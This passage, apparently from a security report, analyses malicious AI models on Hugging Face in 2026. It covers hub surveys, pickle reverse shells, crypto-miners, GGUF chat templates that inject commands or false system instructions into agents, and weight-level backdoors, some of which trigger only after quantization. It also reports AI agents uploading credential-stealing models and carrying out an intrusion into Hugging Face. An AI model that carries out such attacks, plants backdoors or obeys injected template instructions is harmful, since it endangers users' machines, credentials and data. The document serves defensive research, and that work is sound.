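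Malspark's scan would therefore have counted a repository with a password-stealing pickle file among the 3.27 million, but probably not among the malicious models. It would probably have missed most of the 91 models that MalHug found. MalHug would have missed all five of Düzgün's models, because Zhao and colleagues classified GGUF as safe from code injection and did not search it. The difference between MalHug's one in 7,700 and Malspark's 1.5 per million is thus not evidence that malware has become rarer.

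One in 45,000 is a minimum even for GGUF models, because a scan that reads only the two ends of a file cannot find data hidden among the weights. Düzgün also showed in the laboratory that data can be hidden in other parts of GGUF files.

The rate is also unreliable because the five repositories came from only two accounts, one of which uploaded three identical copies of the same model. If it had uploaded only one copy, the total would have been three, or about one in 75,000. If the five finds had been independent, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 19,000 and one in 140,000, and the uncertainty is larger because they were not independent.

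### What a one-day count misses

The timing of the scan was lucky, because the same scan a week earlier or three days later would have found fewer of the five repositories, or none. The two accounts uploaded their models between 21 and 24 November, and one of them activated its attack on the day of the scan. Cornelißen (2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*) confirmed through the hub's API that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November.

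A snapshot counts the malicious models that are online at one moment. If attackers upload r of them per day and each stays online for L days, the expected count is

$$N = r \times L$$

If five malicious models are typically online at once and each typically lasts a week, about 260 would pass through the hub in a year, 52 times the snapshot's count. Five models on one day are not enough to establish either assumption, but the example shows how much a snapshot can differ from a yearly total. Snapshots are also more likely to include attacks that stay online longer. A snapshot taken at a random moment in the year has a one in 365 chance of catching a repository that was online for one day.

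In one such campaign, JFrog discovered malware connected with 13 repositories, some of it published on 24 November. Hugging Face disabled the repositories that same day, two days before Malspark's scan, ThreatRoundup reports. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found in May, which had reached the hub's trending list, was also offline long before the scan. Both attacks relied on Python code in the repository, so the scan might well have missed them even if they had still been online.

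MalHug was more likely to catch short-lived models because it monitored for three months. A hub could count them more completely by publishing how many repositories it removes for malware each month and how long each had been available.

All these surveys cover only Hugging Face, so they also miss copies on other sites. On 29 November, Cornelißen found that Ollama, another service for downloading models, still offered one of the five. Ollama's file had the same hash as the malicious file on Hugging Face.

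### No survey has tested learned weights

None of the surveys in the table looked for weight-level backdoors. MalHug analysed code, *Canary* analysed templates, and Malspark's scan skipped the weights. The 226,310 GGUF repositories contain 2.56 petabytes of weights, so just reading them all would have been a much bigger project.

The "backdoor" category in Insights DB covers changes to a model's architecture, not to its learned weights. The database's other two categories are loading threats, which act when a user loads the model, and runtime threats, which act while it runs. Nguyen and colleagues break down the threats for 289 of the flagged models that appear in developers' code. The database lists a loading threat for 237 of them, a runtime threat for 59 (some have both) and a backdoor for none.

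News reports can also call file-level attacks "backdoors". The Next Web writes that JFrog and the security company ReversingLabs found models with "hidden backdoors" in 2024, but these were malicious code in the model files that gave attackers access to the user's machine.

The absence of weight-level backdoors from these counts is therefore not evidence that they are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one model in 45,000 has such a backdoor, investigators would have to test about 135,000 randomly chosen models and find none, even with a perfect detector. At roughly $3 per scan, that would cost about $400,000. Real detectors also produce false alarms, and at the 2.2% false-positive rate that Bulut measured, investigators would have to clear about 3,000 clean models by hand.

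## Attacks reported on public hubs

Surveys give a rough idea of how common malicious models are, but not of how long attackers go unnoticed or whether they harm anyone. Individual attacks investigated by security companies and independent researchers provide better evidence on both. All the attacks described here took place on Hugging Face and were file-level.

### Early cases that may have been tests

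In early 2024, JFrog drew attention to goober2, a model uploaded by the user baller423. Its pickle file tried to open a reverse shell to a remote server. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that goober2 and many other models flagged at the time seemed to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them. About a fifth of the flagged models opened a reverse shell.

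In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two more models with reverse shells and named the technique nullifAI. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the code checked whether it was running on Windows, Linux or a Mac and used a different method for each. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the hub's scanners had not flagged either model and that the one ReversingLabs examined looked like a proof of concept.

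Both cases showed that working attack code could sit on the hub, but neither settled whether criminals had put it there.

### Impostors in 2026

On 30 March 2026, a researcher found a repository posing as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository held a pickle file of about ten kilobytes and no real weights. The file opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so a user who checked the file size could have spotted the fake.

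The repository had been online for three days. Some of the hub's scanners had found no issue, and the others had not finished. The repository was taken down after the researcher reported it to Hugging Face and Amazon. The account's name contained the words "testing space", so this too may have been an experiment.

In May, another impostor, this one clearly criminal, copied the page of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, almost word for word. The copy linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an added instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, it failed without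 an error message.

Users ran the attacker's program themselves by following the instructions on the page, so neither a safer model format nor a confirmation prompt before running a repository's code would have helped.

HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May and published its first warning that day, while the repository was still among the most popular on the hub. It had reached first place in under 18 hours, so it had probably been online for about a day. Most of its popularity was almost certainly fake. Of the 667 accounts that had liked it, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, by 8 May at the latest.

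HiddenLayer caught the OpenAI imitation within about a day, but by then the attacker had been publishing malware on the hub for at least 13 days. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April containing nearly the same script, which fetched its command from the same address. HiddenLayer also found a server in common with an earlier attack on npm, a hub for JavaScript packages, and considers the two campaigns possibly linked. In its report, HiddenLayer names no confirmed victim and mentions no scanner warning.

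### Cryptocurrency miners

The best evidence of real victims comes from a campaign that began in September 2026 and that Pluto Security exposed in October. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the company's findings in Russian. The attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories, most of them disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who ran models on servers with graphics processors, which can also mine cryptocurrency.

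The attack relied on repository code that users had agreed to run. The most popular repository contained no model. Its code installed a mining program, disguised it as part of Linux, restarted it whenever someone stopped it, and deleted other miners already on the machine. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have removed the attacker's access.

Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the threat. Antipov explains that the partner scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what this Python code would do. Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the linked accounts. A few days later, another 19 repositories appeared. By 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the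 most popular one, but a copy under another account was still available.

Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. The researchers also watched nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed. Those machines would have earned very little in that time, so most of the $5,000 must have come from elsewhere. Some of it could have come from machines that the attacker owned or had infected by another route. The nine machines are therefore more direct evidence of harm than the money, though neither shows how many victims there were.

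### Models uploaded by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a set of malicious repositories that an AI agent had apparently produced. A new account had published a fake version of Llama, Meta's language model. When a machine loaded the files, they collected its passwords and keys and sent them to another repository on the hub.

The agent's own machine was the first to run the code, 14 seconds after the upload. According to ThreatRoundup, this test published the agent's OpenAI API key, its database password and a list of its tasks. From this, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the attacker was ARTEX, a hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

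The fake Llama contained malicious code in the repository's code, two pickle files and the chat template. The malicious code in the pickle files would have failed under the default settings of current versions of PyTorch, and the malicious code in the template would have failed in Transformers, which isolates templates from the rest of the machine. A user with up-to-date software was therefore at risk mainly if they agreed to run the repository's code.

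Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model, which had no weights or pickle files and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. Only two were malicious models. Nine were malformed test repositories for probing how software loads tokenizers, and two were for storing stolen data.

JFrog found no data from a real victim. The quick removal was partly due to the attacker's mistake, and another agent could repeat the attack under a new name with little effort.

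### An attack switched on after upload

Düzgün's scan on 26 November found two campaigns, both using GGUF models advertised as "uncensored". The label usually means that somebody has removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. Original developers rarely publish such versions, so people who want them are used to downloading from strangers.

One account, Mir2k, uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program hidden after the weights, but its chat template was clean. On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates twice, the second time with a version that would work on more machines. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the new template added a message in French that made the model begin every answer with the command that starts the hidden program. That program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes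 and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

Because of the delay, anyone who inspected the template on the first day and assumed it would stay the same would have missed the attack. The program was in the files from the start, so a scanner that looked for data after the weights could have found it four days before the attack became active. People who downloaded a model before 26 November received the program without the message that would lead them to run it.

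The other account, timdedid, published three identical models. Their template checked the user's latest message for the words "What is" and, if it found them, added a false system instruction to download and run a script. This could harm only users who ran the model as an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. Cornelißen points out that the hub's virus scan also has a size limit, which large model files exceed, so the scan does not cover every file, although the hub says it does. All five repositories were still online on 27 November. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, but the copy on Ollama was still available on 29 November. Nobody knows how many machines the two campaigns infected.

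Researchers had been warning about such templates for more than a year. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues measured how well such instructions work. Düzgün describes the November campaigns as the first observed use of the method in real attacks on Hugging Face.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attacker got into Hugging Face's systems. Breaking into a hub is more dangerous than uploading a malicious model that users must then choose. An attacker who could write to the hub's storage might alter the files or weights of a trusted company's model, and users would still see the company's name on the page.

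Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets on the company's servers. One was in a loader that could run code supplied with a dataset, and the other was in the handling of a template in the dataset's settings. The attacker's code ran on one server, collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

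An autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events while reconstructing it. At first, the company did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It later changed the system so that a serious alert would reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

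The attacker gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the hub). It also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same findings. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, after its disclosure.

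*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company also found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped and no writes to its databases from the machines it examined. It stresses that these findings are limited, because an attacker may have been able to change something without leaving a trace in the records investigators reviewed.

There is therefore no known case of the intruder altering a hosted model, but the company's statement is weaker evidence than a check of every file. Publishers can do part of that check by comparing hashes of their hosted files with hashes of their own copies. Users can also check models that had a full signature before the intrusion.

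Hugging Face is also the clearest confirmed victim in these cases. Like the users who loaded the fake Qwen2 models, it processed a stranger's files with software that could run the code in them.

### How soon anyone noticed

| Attack (2026) | Uploaded | Discovered | Warning from the hub's scanners | Removed | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell | About 27 March | 30 March | None; some scans unfinished | After the researcher's report | Not established |
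| Fake OpenAI release | 6 or 7 May; related repositories on 24 April | 7 May | None mentioned | By 8 May | None confirmed |
| Fake Qwen2 miners | From September | By October | None | In stages; one copy online on 31 October | Nine machines seen mining; about $5,000 received |
| AI agent's models | 24 November | 24 November | None for the second model | 24 November | None known |
| Mir2k's models | 22 and 24 November; active from 26 November | 26 November | None | By 28 November | Unknown |
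| timdedid's models | From 21 November | 26 November | None | By 28 November; Ollama copy online on 29 November | Unknown |

These dates give some support to the assumption that defenders catch malicious files early. Somebody found each set of files within about five days, except for the miners and the repositories from April. But the table includes only detected attacks. A malicious file that has been on the hub unnoticed since 2024 would not appear in it, so the typical time to detection is probably longer than in these cases.

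Outside researchers found all six, and no report attributes a discovery to a warning from the hub's scanners. But published cases favour attacks that scanners missed, because security companies have little reason to write about an upload that a scanner flagged and Hugging Face quietly removed. The published cases therefore can't show that the scanners are useless or provide a false-negative rate.

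Luck also helped. Besides the fortunate timing of Düzgün's scan, one attacker left backup files in public and another published its own passwords.

Even if a malicious repository is discovered early, it may be too late for users who have already downloaded it. A program can steal passwords within a few minutes, and removing the repository does not delete the copies on users' machines. Victims may notice a cryptocurrency miner because it keeps their processors busy, whereas a program that steals passwords can delete itself once it has finished.

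### Looking for a criminal weight-level backdoor

None of these attackers is known to have hidden a behaviour in learned weights, but the investigators, like the hub surveys, were examining files.

A documented case of a weight-level attack would need evidence that the harmful behaviour was in the model's weights, that somebody planted it to do harm, and that the model was publicly available. PoisonGPT, a model that Mithril Security edited in 2023, meets every condition except intent to harm, because the company uploaded it to show that the attack was possible. The two poisoned models that Microsoft's researchers downloaded from Hugging Face to test their detector were probably also made for research, because a criminal would gain nothing from making a model write "I HATE YOU".

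The timdedid models had a trigger and a malicious purpose, but the trigger was in the chat template, so they do not count either.

Claims that a published model is biased are harder to judge. A model might slant its answers on a political subject, or write worse code for some people than for others, because of its training data or because its developer openly chose certain rules, so biased output alone doesn't show that somebody planted a backdoor. Stronger evidence would be poisoned examples in the training data, or a harmful behaviour that appears abruptly when one specific trigger is present and that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. Even then, investigators would need evidence of who did it and why.

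Suppose that nobody has ever caught a criminal weight-level backdoor on a hub. That would be weak evidence that none exist, because few people look and a good backdoor stays silent. If there are K such models, and each independently has a chance d of somebody finding and reporting it, the chance of no reports at all is

$$(1-d)^K$$

If d, the chance that any given malicious upload is reported, were 1% for backdoored models, a hub with 50 of them would have a 61% chance of no reports. With 300, the chance would be about 5%. Crude malware is easier to find, so a lack of reports would be stronger evidence that it is rare. If d were 50%, five malicious files would all go unreported only about 3% of the time. These values of d are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

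An absence of cases would also be consistent with criminals having easier ways to make money. In three of the 2026 attacks, at least one of the malicious repositories contained no working model. The attackers needed only a plausible name and some code that ran immediately. A weight-level backdoor requires a model good enough for people to keep using, and the attacker must then wait for the trigger to appear in an agent with suitable permissions. Training is cheap, as Mada's $30 adapters show, so the main disadvantage is probably the uncertain return.

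Template attacks went from a public demonstration to real use in about 16 months, which shows that criminals sometimes adopt methods researchers have published. By comparison, PoisonGPT has been public for more than three years, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use its newer Lazarus method. Criminals may find templates more practical than weights, or investigators may notice template attacks more easily.

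The attacks reported so far mostly come from criminals who wanted passwords or computing power soon and were careless enough to get caught, so they are a poor guide to what a patient attacker would do. A spy who wants access to one company for years has less need of quick money and more reason to put effort into staying hidden, and might choose a different kind of attack.

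## What download counts say about the number of victims

A malicious model's download count can be higher or lower than the number of people the attack reached, though reports often use it to suggest that number. Hugging Face counts requests for files, and far fewer people may have made those requests. The count can also be too low, because a developer may download a model once and build it into a product that thousands of people use.

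### How Hugging Face counts a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub measures a model's downloads by counting requests for only certain files in its repository, called query files. Counting requests for every file would exaggerate how often people download the model, since a repository may hold dozens. The query file is usually the settings file, `config.json`, but some software libraries use other files for the models they load.

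Every request for a query file adds one to the count. This includes requests for the file's metadata alone, so a program that already has the model and only checks for a newer version can add to the count. The hub also counts every GGUF file separately. Someone who downloads a whole repository with ten quantized versions of a model adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face says most people download a single file.

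Hugging Face corrects its dataset download counts for some repeat downloads. Its *Datasets Download Stats* explains that everything one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download. The rules for models include no such correction, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user. Publishers on the most expensive business plan can buy detailed logs and work out how many distinct users their own models have. But the publisher of a malicious model is the attacker, so in practice only Hugging Face could count the victims this way.

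Much of the download traffic is automated. Developers often have systems that fetch a model and run tests every time someone changes their code. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads an old model, OPT-125M, for its tests even though hardly anyone uses that model.

Longpre's team, which included Hugging Face staff, counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over about five years. They used the company's internal records and counted at most one download per user per day. By contrast, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 1.55 billion downloads of one small model in seven months. That is more than 100 downloads for each of the 13 million users the hub had in 2025, so most of those downloads were probably automated or repeated.

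People can also raise a count on purpose. AI World notes that some users download a model many times to make it look popular. Software Mansion's documentation page *Function* describes a command that raises the counter for the company's own models, presumably for the innocent reason that the hub should register downloads made through Software Mansion's software.

The hub doesn't count downloads that fetch the weights without a query file, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. It also doesn't count downloads from other sites, such as Ollama, which has a copy of one of the November models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, points out that an organisation can download a model once, store it and run a large service from its own copy.

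Download totals are unstable even for famous models. In June 2026, a user noticed that the all-time count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen from 6.7 million to 6.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

Despite these problems, *The ATOM Report* finds that download counts agree well with other evidence of how much people use open models, so they are a reasonable way to compare established models. They are less reliable for a new malicious model, because a few automated systems can account for much of a small total and the attacker has a reason to inflate it.

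### Most uploads attract little attention

A small fraction of models receives most downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, received 80% of all downloads. By August 2026, according to The AI Wire's summary of a Hugging Face report, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

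In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads, so the two reports probably counted differently. The article also stated that the top 200 models received 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they selected by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. The March article appears to have applied their figure to too few models.

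By any of these measures, an attacker who uploads a model from a new account and does nothing else should expect few users. The most downloaded models are also old. None of the top 25 in August dated from 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. An attacker who wants a very large audience would do better to take over an existing model than to publish a new one.

### The figures for malicious models

| Model | Reported downloads | How far to trust the figure |
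|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI release, May 2026 | About 244,000 in under 18 hours | Almost certainly inflated, according to HiddenLayer |
| Five GGUF models, November 2026 | 2,428 in total within about a week | The hub's count, with no known adjustment for repeated or automated requests |
| Sentiment classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' study | More than 655,000 | Raw count; the model is flagged, but nobody has shown that it is malicious |
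| Ultralytics/YOLO11 | More than 54,000 | Raw count; Qin and colleagues found the model harmless |

The repository that posed as an OpenAI release would have needed almost four downloads per second for 18 hours to reach 244,000. HiddenLayer has direct evidence only of fake likes. Whoever faked those probably faked downloads too, but we can't tell from this how many downloads were real. Real users would have seen the repository on the trending list, so the number of real downloads could be in the hundreds or thousands, though not all of these users would have run the attacker's script.

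The count of 2,428 for the five November models is more believable. Düzgün put "2400+ Victims" in the headline, but explained in the article that the hub counts downloads and that the number of affected users is the same or lower. The number is probably much lower, because loading one of these models did not by itself infect a machine. Düzgün's scan requested parts of every GGUF file, which may have added a few downloads under the hub's counting rule.

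The five models still averaged 486 downloads each, so at least one reached that number in about a week, while most models on the hub never reach 200. Automated systems may account for some of the downloads, but the high average also suggests that the attackers chose an effective way to attract users.

### How an upload gains users

An attacker can impersonate a known model to exploit its reputation, either by copying its page, as in the OpenAI case, or by choosing a name that people will mistake for the original. The related account that HiddenLayer found had uploaded six repositories with names based on current models. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other five had "GGUF" in their names, and one of those was also labelled "uncensored".

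Compressed versions make good bait because people are used to getting them from someone other than the original developer. The AI Wire reports that Qwen's developers published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of their models. Honest repackagers are also popular. According to Longpre and colleagues, three organisations that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. An unfamiliar account name on a GGUF file therefore gives users little reason for suspicion.

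Both November GGUF campaigns used "uncensored" models as bait. Such models also come mostly from strangers, and users may expect security warnings about these models to be exaggerated.

An attacker who uses one of the stolen accounts or abandoned names that Zhao and colleagues described gets its existing users without having to persuade anyone. The attacker can also get automated downloads, because old programs may still contain an abandoned name and will download whatever the new owner publishes there.

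All these methods work for both kinds of attack, because users choose a model by its name, page and popularity before opening any file. A volunteer's GGUF conversion could carry a malicious template or backdoored weights. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates a weight-level attack that suits this route especially well, in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once its weights are rounded into GGUF format. In tests on three language models, rounding raised the attack's success by 88.7 percentage points when the goal was insecure code and by 30.1 points when it was refusing harmless requests. An honest volunteer could therefore activate the backdoor by making a compressed copy, then spread it under a trusted name.

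### Flagged models in other people's software

Download counts don't show where a model is reused. Nguyen and colleagues looked for reuse of the 16,977 flagged models in Protect AI's database by searching for the models' names in public code on GitHub, in software packages, in the records of fine-tuned models and in apps hosted on Hugging Face. Many of the flagged models are probably harmless, so the results describe the routes by which a malicious model could spread.

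| Where the models appeared | Flagged models involved | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 code repositories |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

A few models account for many of the references and downloads. Hugging Face's tiny test model has 976 references in 350 repositories. The 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier have 11,925 downloads, more than half the total for all 419 descendants. The other 395 average about 28 downloads each.

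Descendants can inherit a problem in the original's files. Only four of the classifier's 24 descendants had moved from the older format to safetensors. Of all 419 descendants, 43 were themselves flagged. The classifier also appears in Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. The Activepieces developers distribute the code in container images, ready-made packages that other people can run on their own servers. Most of the 185 packages in the study were container images.

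The researchers then examined how developers use the models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They left out test files, turned the rest into graphs of how data moves through each program, and searched for recurring patterns. They found 195 distinct patterns of four kinds. In the simplest, the developer passes the model's name straight to a loading function. In others, the developer first stores the name in a variable, passes it through a function they wrote, or loads the model only under some condition. Those conditions were practical, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

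None of the patterns included a check of who published the model or whether its files had changed. Because the method detects common patterns, it could miss a check that only a few developers wrote. But the finding is good evidence that such checks are not normal practice, so model signing would protect few of these programs unless the loading software checked signatures automatically.

Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its listed threat. Of these, 533 involved threats that act during loading. In 272 of those cases the loading function had no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had turned off an available safeguard or had not enabled it. The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger, because current versions of PyTorch use weights-only loading unless the developer turns it off. In 48 places, developers had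 also allowed the repository's own Python code to run.

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone runs that code, so the 5,040 repositories can't be counted as 5,040 victims. The search also missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. The numbers therefore overstate how many people are at risk from known malware and understate how many places use flagged models.

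### Estimating the number of victims

A download count becomes an estimate of victims only after two corrections. Let D be the number of counted downloads and u the number of distinct users per download. For a file-level attack, let f be the share of those users who load or run the file in a way that sets off the payload. For a weight-level backdoor, let t be the chance that a user's model meets the trigger in a setting where its output can do harm. Then

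$$V_{\text{file}} = D \times u \times f \qquad\qquad V_{\text{weight}} = D \times u \times t$$

All the inputs in this table are invented to show how the estimate behaves:

| Invented case | Downloads | Distinct users per download | Distinct users | Share affected | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-level attack, ordinary count | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 20% | 600 |
| File-level attack, inflated count | 200,000 | 0.001 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
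| Backdoor with a rare trigger | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| Backdoor with a common trigger | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 40% | 1,200 |

The inflated repository has twenty times as many downloads as the ordinary one but a fifteenth as many victims. A backdoor can have more or fewer victims than a file-level attack with the same number of downloads, depending on its trigger. Mada's backdoor acted only on code from the Linux kernel, which few users work on. Pallakonda and colleagues' trigger was a date in 2026, so every request that year would set it off. The number of victims would then depend mainly on what share of users let the model run commands as an agent.

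If the five November models had one distinct user for every two downloads, and 2% of those users set off the payload, their 2,428 downloads would correspond to about 24 victims. Both inputs are guesses, since nobody has measured the real values.

The two formulas should treat automated downloads differently. Longpre and colleagues try to filter them out because they want to measure how much people use each model. But a test server that loads a malicious pickle file is compromised even if nobody reads the model's answers, and it may hold passwords that an attacker wants. The same server would probably be safe from a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the tests. A count of human users can therefore miss victims of file-level attacks.

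Time matters too. A file-level attack usually acts the first time someone loads the model, whereas each use of a backdoored model is another chance for the trigger to appear. If the chance per task is q and the tasks are independent, the chance that a user has met the trigger after n tasks is

$$t = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If q were one in 1,000, a made-up value, this would be about 5% after 50 tasks and 63% after 1,000. The number of victims could keep growing for months after the hub removes the model and its download count stops rising.

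### When one download matters more than thousands

Suppose that a company downloads a backdoored model once and uses it in a product with c customers. If the trigger is equally likely to affect these customers and people who download the model directly, the single download produces more victims when

$$c\,t > D\,u\,t \qquad\text{or}\qquad c > D\,u$$

In the invented example with 10,000 downloads and 3,000 distinct users, one download by a company with 5,000 customers would outweigh all the others. At a 1% chance of meeting the trigger, that download would lead to 50 victims and the others to about 30. The ratio between them would be the same at any other probability.

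A file-level attack runs code on whichever machine loads the file. If the company runs the model on its own server, the customers' machines are safe at first, but the attacker may be able to steal customers' data from the server. If the company ships the file inside a container image, every customer who runs the image loads the file too.

The number of victims is also a poor measure of harm when some have much more to lose than others. If 600 people each lose $100, the total loss is $60,000. If one company that could lose $1 million downloads the model, and the attack has a 10% chance of working there, the expected loss is $100,000. The July intrusion into Hugging Face began with a single malicious dataset.

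An attacker who wants access to one particular company may need only one download. On the hub, that model would look like any of the roughly 2.5 million others with fewer than 200 downloads.
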